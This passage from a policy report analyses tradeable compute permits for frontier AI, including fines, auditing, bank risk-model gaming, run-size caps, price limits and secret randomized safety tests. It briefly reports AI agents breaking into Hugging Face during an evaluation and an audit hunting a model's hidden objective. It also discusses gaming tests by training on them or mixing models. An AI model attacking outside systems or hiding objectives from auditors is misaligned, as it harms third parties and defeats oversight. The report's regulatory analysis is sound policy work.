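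The condition is harder to meet for AI. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could pay up to $1.2 billion. If it gained $500 million by hiding compute, the regulator would need more than a 41.7% chance of catching it (500 ÷ 1,200). Two independent inspections, each with a 25% chance of finding the hidden compute, would be just enough, because at least one would find it 44% of the time.

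If the regulator also made the developer pay back the $500 million, getting caught would cost $1.7 billion, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall to 29%. But regulators don't always impose the maximum fine. If the developer expected a fine of only $400 million and could keep its gain, cheating would pay even if the regulator was certain to catch it.

California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Developers would gain more from breaking a compute quota than from breaking SB 53, which doesn't ration compute, and a penalty of that size would do almost nothing to deter them.

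The gain from cheating could also be much more than $500 million. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, and can't cancel about 80% of it. The part it can't cancel averages about $3.5 billion a month. If a bad audit result left a third of that compute idle for a month, the company would waste about $1.15 billion, nearly as much as the maximum fine in the example. It would lose less if it could use the idle chips to serve customers.

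Fines may therefore be too small to deter a company that expects a very large gain. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could restrict access for customers that break the rules. This would be a more serious threat to a developer that rents its chips, but a developer with its own data centres could ignore it unless the government could shut them down.

### Banks that estimated their own risks

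The chance of catching a violation also depends on whether the regulator can prove that a figure is false. It can compare a report of chip-hours with the records, but nobody may be able to show that a wrong risk estimate was dishonest. This matters for Christoph's proposal because a developer's risk weight would determine how many permits it needs.

Bank regulators have used risk weights for decades. A bank has to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, or capital, to absorb losses if borrowers don't repay. Since 2007, European rules have let banks with approved models estimate their borrowers' chances of default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital they need. The table shows how much capital the 2007 formula requires for a typical €100 million loan to a large company.

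| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 1.0% | €7.4 million |
| 1.5% | €8.4 million |

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested these estimates with records of individual loans in Germany. Banks introduced their models in stages, so a bank could have some loans under its own model and others still under the standard rules. The researchers compared the two groups and checked the banks' estimates against how many borrowers later defaulted.

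Loans under the banks' own models had lower risk weights but higher default rates and larger losses. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers found that the models understated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If the true chance of default in the table were 1.5%, an estimate one point too low would cut required capital by about a third. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

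The financial crisis began soon after the new rules, so even honest forecasts might have been too optimistic. But the crisis also affected loans under the standard rules, and it wouldn't explain why banks charged more for loans they had reported as safer. Supervisors had approved the models in advance, but this didn't prevent the problem.

Christoph would have independent evaluators set the weights, so developers would have less control over the weights than banks had over their models. But the evaluators would still rely on information from the developers, who would have millions of dollars at stake. The evaluators would also lack the evidence that exposed the German banks, because AI has no equivalent of a count of loan defaults.

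In 2017 international bank regulators agreed to limit how much banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard rules would produce. A similar minimum for AI would limit the damage from lenient evaluators, though it would also reduce the reward for exceptionally good safeguards.

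### AI audits in late 2026

The audits with the best access are voluntary. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting the kind of outside evaluators he had proposed for every company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Auditors with more access to a model can find problems that others miss. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team that could examine the model's parameters and training data found it, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. But Goyal and colleagues also note a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outsiders who see less but are more independent. An embedded evaluator works in the company's offices and depends on its continued cooperation.

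The White House accord of September 29 covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, but the accord isn't legally binding. The deadline for appointing auditors is a month before the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will have the same arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat.

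Illinois's yearly audits won't begin until 2028, but New York City already has an audit law for a different kind of AI. Since July 2023, employers there that use automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly independent audit for bias and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their software, and outsiders usually can't tell which software they use.

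OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry into how its agents broke into Hugging Face. It limited the outside investigators' time, questions and access to the main model, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. METR still reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In six days, the investigators learned a good deal about what the agents had done, but they couldn't test whether the main model would do it again.

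California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. Goyal and colleagues explain that developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Under a quota that only counted tests, OpenAI might even have received credit for that evaluation.

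## What a workable scheme would need

No existing proposal deals with all the problems that other quota schemes have run into. The design below, made up for this report, combines rules a government could adopt, each meant to guard against one of those problems. Its numbers are invented to show how the rules would affect one another.

### Rules for compute

The government would set a yearly total for large training runs and auction permits for it, each covering 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers could resell their permits but not save them for a later year, and they would have to buy them before training. Growiec and colleagues argue that selling permits for chips and robots before companies build anything makes the charge harder to evade than a tax.

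The scheme would cap the size of any single training run, no matter how much its developer was willing to pay. A cap is cruder than requiring extra permits for larger runs, but it works even if nobody knows how quickly risk rises with size. A run's size would include the compute used for any earlier model it builds on, so developers could not avoid the cap by splitting a run. The scheme would also limit the share of permits that any one company could hold.

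The total would also shrink as algorithms improved. In year *t* it would be

F₀hᵗ / Gₜ.

F₀ is the starting total of permits, *h* is the yearly growth in effective training the government will accept, and Gₜ is the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency since the start. If the government accepts growth of 50% a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a total of 100 permits falls to 50 after one year and 25 after two. The limit on each run would fall in the same proportion.

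### Three developers and 100 permits

Suppose three developers, Large, Medium and Small, would use 100, 60 and 40 permits' worth of compute a year without a cap. The government issues 100 permits, half the total they would use. Large and Small each lose n² million dollars of profit by giving up *n* permits' worth of compute, and Medium loses half as much. For example, giving up ten costs Large $100 million and Medium $50 million.

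Uniform limits would cut each developer's compute by half. In an auction, each developer would keep buying permits until the next one cost more than it was worth to that developer. The table assumes that no developer bids low to bring the price down.

| | Large | Medium | Small | Permit price | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform limits | 50 | 30 | 20 | – | $3.35 billion |
| Auction, no holding limit | 75 | 10 | 15 | $50 million | $2.5 billion |
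| Auction, holding limit of 60% | 60 | 20 | 20 | $40 million | $2.8 billion |

With the holding limit, Large buys ten more permits than it would get under uniform limits, and Medium buys ten fewer. This saves $550 million, or 16%. At the holding limit, Large would still pay about $80 million for another permit, twice the market price, so removing the limit would raise the saving to $850 million.

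The developers would also pay the government $4 billion for the permits. Society as a whole would not lose that money, but the developers would prefer uniform limits unless the government returned most of it to them.

Now suppose that no run may use more than 20 permits, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The next table assumes that risk grows with the square of a run's size and that a run using one permit carries one unit of risk. Each developer puts its permits into as few runs as the rules allow.

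| | Largest run without a run limit | Total risk without a run limit | Total risk with a run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform limits | 50 permits | 3,800 | 1,800 |
| Auction, no holding limit | 75 permits | 5,950 | 1,750 |
| Auction, holding limit of 60% | 60 permits | 4,400 | 2,000 |

The run limit stops Large from putting all 60 of its permits into one model. It has to train three smaller ones instead, which cuts the total risk by more than half. Trading then adds little risk compared with uniform limits.

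Once there is a run limit, the holding limit doesn't reduce this kind of risk, and in the example it slightly increases the risk. It can still stop Large from buying permits just to keep them from its rivals, and it serves as a backstop if a developer gets around the run limit. A government that wasn't worried about either problem could drop the holding limit and save $300 million a year.

The first table calculates lost profits with the run limit already in place, so it excludes the cost of the limit itself, which could be large. If a run's commercial value is proportional to its size to the power of 1.5, one run of 60 permits is worth 73% more than three runs of 20.

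### A floor and a ceiling on the price

The auction price depends on how much compute developers want, which the government can't predict well. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposes handling this kind of uncertainty by combining pollution permits with charges. The government pays firms a small subsidy for each permit they don't use and charges a higher penalty for each unit of pollution they have no permit for. Nobody would sell a permit for less than the subsidy or buy one for more than the penalty, so the price stays between the two. Firms pollute less than the cap allows if cuts turn out to be cheap, and more if cuts turn out to be very expensive.

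Carbon markets usually do this by changing how many permits they sell. California does not sell permits below a minimum price. In February 2026 its auction settled at that minimum, $27.94, and some permits went unsold, according to E&E News' *Prices sag in California's latest carbon auction*. By November the price was $32.88, according to KALW's *California's 'cap-and-invest' revenues may not help state meet transit, housing needs* (2026).

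California also keeps permits in reserve for when prices are high. The *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025) from CARB, the state's air regulator, lists about 67 million permits at $65.31 and 90 million at $83.92. If those run out, the state sells as many extra units as companies need at a fixed ceiling price. Under the rules as of September 2024, which Justia reproduces, only companies short of permits can buy these units. The state has to spend the money on cutting at least as many tonnes of emissions elsewhere.

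The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in eastern US states, has a weaker price ceiling because its reserve is limited. In 2026 the reserve held 7.85 million permits, a tenth of the yearly cap, for sale if the price passed $18.22. RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026) records that bidders bought all of them in March and the price still rose to $24.99. In June, with no reserve left, the price reached $35 (RGGI, 2026). *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026) reports a September price of $37.65.

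In the example with three developers, suppose the government sets a floor of $20 million and a ceiling of $60 million, and will sell any number of extra permits at the ceiling. The table shows what happens if all three want 40% less compute than expected, or 50% more.

| Compute wanted with no cap | Price with no floor or ceiling | Permits sold with both |
|---|---|---|
| 120 permits | $10 million | 80 |
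| 200 permits | $40 million | 100 |
| 300 permits | $73 million | 120 |

If the government had only ten extra permits to sell, as RGGI's rules would imply, developers in the last row would use 110 permits and the price would rise to about $67 million.

A price between the floor and the ceiling may be unusual. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) used information from before California's carbon market opened to estimate where its price would end up by 2020. It found a 94.8% chance that the price would be at the floor and only a 1.2% chance that it would be between the floor and the reserve. For a version of the market running to 2030, with a much tighter cap, the chance of a price in between was still only 20%. The economy and the weather can change emissions by far more than any carbon price that voters would accept.

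Demand for compute is probably even harder to predict. A compute market might therefore spend most of its time at one limit or the other, and work much like a tax that occasionally switches between two rates.

An auction of compute permits would also have very few bidders. RGGI's June auction had 55, and the largest power company accounts for 17% of expected demand. The standard index of bid concentration, which sums the squares of the bidders' percentage shares, was 523 in that auction. If three bidders split the permits 60%, 20% and 20%, it would be 4,400. RGGI pays an independent firm to look for collusion in every auction, and a firm monitoring compute auctions would face a much greater risk of it.

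### Tests that stay with each model

Every model trained with permits would have to take its own safety tests, and its developer could not buy certificates from anyone else. Some tests would be the same for every model. The regulator would draw the rest at random from a private collection, choosing a larger proportion of the hard tests than of the easy ones. In the earlier example of 80 easy and 20 hard tests, it could draw 15 hard tests and 35 easy ones. Each hard test would then have a 75% chance of being included instead of 50%, and the cost would rise from $5.4 million to about $7.9 million.

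A developer paying $800 million for the permits for a run of 20 could easily afford the $10.8 million to run all 100 tests. The main reason to draw tests at random is to keep them secret, so that developers can't train on them. Suppose the regulator has 60 private hard tests and draws ten for each model. If six of the 60 would reveal a dangerous ability, the draw has a 68% chance of including at least one of them. If the regulator draws 20, the chance is 92%.

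If the three developers trained five models in a year and each model faced ten tests, about 36 of the 60 tests would no longer be secret by the end of the year. The regulator could require developers to build replacements in proportion to their permits, so Large would owe about 22, and Medium and Small seven each. Developers could trade this obligation. If a test costs Large $600,000 to build and Small $300,000, Large could pay Small to build ten of its tests, saving the two companies $3 million in total. The regulator would check each test before giving credit for it, and would never use a company's tests on that company's own models.

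### Deterring unsafe models without excluding safe ones

Tests are sometimes wrong, so a developer with an unsafe model might apply anyway, hoping to pass by chance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies how a regulator could discourage such developers without driving away those with safe models. In its scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on the model's test results. No licence can be worth more than the fee on average if the model breaks the rules, but at least one must be if the model complies.

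Suppose a developer pays a nonrefundable fee of $90 million to apply and earns $900 million if its model passes. Applying is worthwhile only if the chance of passing is above 10%. If unsafe models pass 8% of the time and safe ones 80%, only developers with safe models will apply. But if passing is worth $2 billion, an 8% chance is worth $160 million, which is more than the fee, so developers with unsafe models will apply too. The fee therefore has to rise with the value of the model, or the tests have to become more accurate.

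Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect scheme of this kind is possible only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. The set of failing results must also be closed, which roughly means that it includes its boundary. A checklist of separate tests often breaks the first condition. Suppose a model has to refuse more than 60% of dangerous requests about cyberattacks and more than 60% of those about biological weapons. One model refuses 100% of the cyberattack requests and 50% of the biological weapons requests, another does the reverse, and both fail. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined system refuses 75% of each kind and passes, although neither model is safer.

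A regulator that sees only the answers can't distinguish this mixture from a single model that refuses 75% of each kind. To keep out every such mixture, the regulator would have to require the two percentages to add up to more than 160, which would also exclude the single model. It could instead regulate a weighted average of the two scores, but then a model that helps with biological weapons could still pass if it refused enough requests about cyberattacks.

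The design avoids the worst of this by testing each model separately. The proof applies to regulators who cannot see inside a developer's system. An inspector who can see inside could discover that there were two models and fail both. But a single model might also behave differently at random, which would be harder to separate into parts.

The experiments in the paper support giving extra weight to hard tests. Singh and colleagues compared two models that sort pictures of birds into land birds and waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds were on water, so one model often judged by the background. The researchers trained the other to rely on the background less. The two did about equally well on easy pictures, but the second earned a much more valuable licence because it did better on hard ones, such as waterbirds on land. A regulator should therefore count a test as hard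 because it separates safe models from unsafe ones, not because it is expensive to run. Singh and colleagues tested their ideas only on image models and simulations, and nobody has shown which tests would separate safe frontier models from unsafe ones.

### Is enough left to trade?

With this many restrictions, trading might not be worth the trouble. In the example, only ten of the 100 permits end up with a different developer than under uniform limits, and the trade in new tests saves a few million dollars at most.

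The saving depends partly on what the government would do instead. If it gave all three developers the same limit of about 33 permits, their lost profit would be $4.8 billion, and the auction would save 42% of that. An auction also lets new companies enter and shows roughly what the cap is costing developers. But if the developers' costs were similar, trading would save almost nothing, and the government could drop the market and keep the run limit and the tests.

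### When the ceiling breaks the cap

Anyone who sees the total as a safety limit will object to selling more permits whenever they become expensive. Under RGGI's new rules, for example, the states will sell up to 11.75 million extra permits a year at $19.50 from 2027, and the same number again at $29.25, according to Resources' *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Will See Improvements*. The September 2026 price was already above both. If the states sell the whole reserve every year, the cap will fall by 61% by 2037 instead of 90%, according to the State of Connecticut's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI)*. That would leave nearly four times as many permits in 2037.

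For compute, the best reply is that the price ceiling would not apply to the run limit. When demand is high in the example, the government sells 20 extra permits, which developers can use only for runs within the size limit. Under the square rule, total risk rises from 2,000 to 2,200. This is a worse result than in California, where the state spends the proceeds on equal emissions cuts elsewhere, because an AI regulator would have no similar cuts to buy.

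A small reserve would limit the excess further and might still prevent a price spike like the one in Los Angeles. But governments may release more permits than the announced reserve holds. Caiazza (2026), an opponent of RGGI, says in *RGGI Isn't Working, Can't Work As Configured, and Won't Work* that the RGGI states found another 2.2 million permits for the next auction after the September reserve sold out.

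### When nobody agrees about efficiency

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary so much that the government could easily shrink the total number of permits at the wrong rate. Suppose it expects efficiency to triple each year, but efficiency quadruples. If the government cuts the total from 100 permits to 50 and then to 25, effective training compute reaches four times its starting level after two years, instead of the target of 2.25 times.

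The formula can limit this error because Gₜ measures the whole gain since the start. If the regulator discovers its mistake after a year, it issues about 19 permits the next year instead of 25, and effective training reaches three times its starting level. That is still a third above the target, but the percentage gap has stopped growing. The regulator could also issue fewer permits at first and sell more later, since it can't take back a model that a developer has already trained.

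Developers would want the measured gain to be small. They might keep a new method secret, but it is hard to sell a model without showing customers how good it is. The regulator could compare each new model's results with the compute used to train it. This would work less well for models that a company used only internally, unless inspectors could test those too.

### Why not regulate risk directly?

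The design needs compute meters, yearly efficiency estimates, a supply of secret tests and someone to watch the market. A government that could manage all this might do better to estimate the risk from each company and limit that. Governments also tend not to adopt complicated schemes. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, note that governments rarely use the more inventive ways economists have found to price pollution. Even California's fairly conventional emissions market has needed eight rule updates in 13 years (CARB, 2026), and a compute market would need new figures every year.

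But these tasks are easier to check than an estimate of catastrophic risk, and if one figure is wrong, the other limits may still hold. If the government underestimates total compute, for example, the limit on the size of each recorded run still applies. By contrast, a company that obtained a falsely low risk estimate could do more of every restricted activity.

The regulator would still have to judge risk when deciding how large a run may be and which tests matter, but it would make those decisions in public and for all developers at once. It could start with the run limit and the tests, which need no auction, price ceiling or market monitor, and add tradeable permits later if developers' costs turned out to differ enough to justify them.
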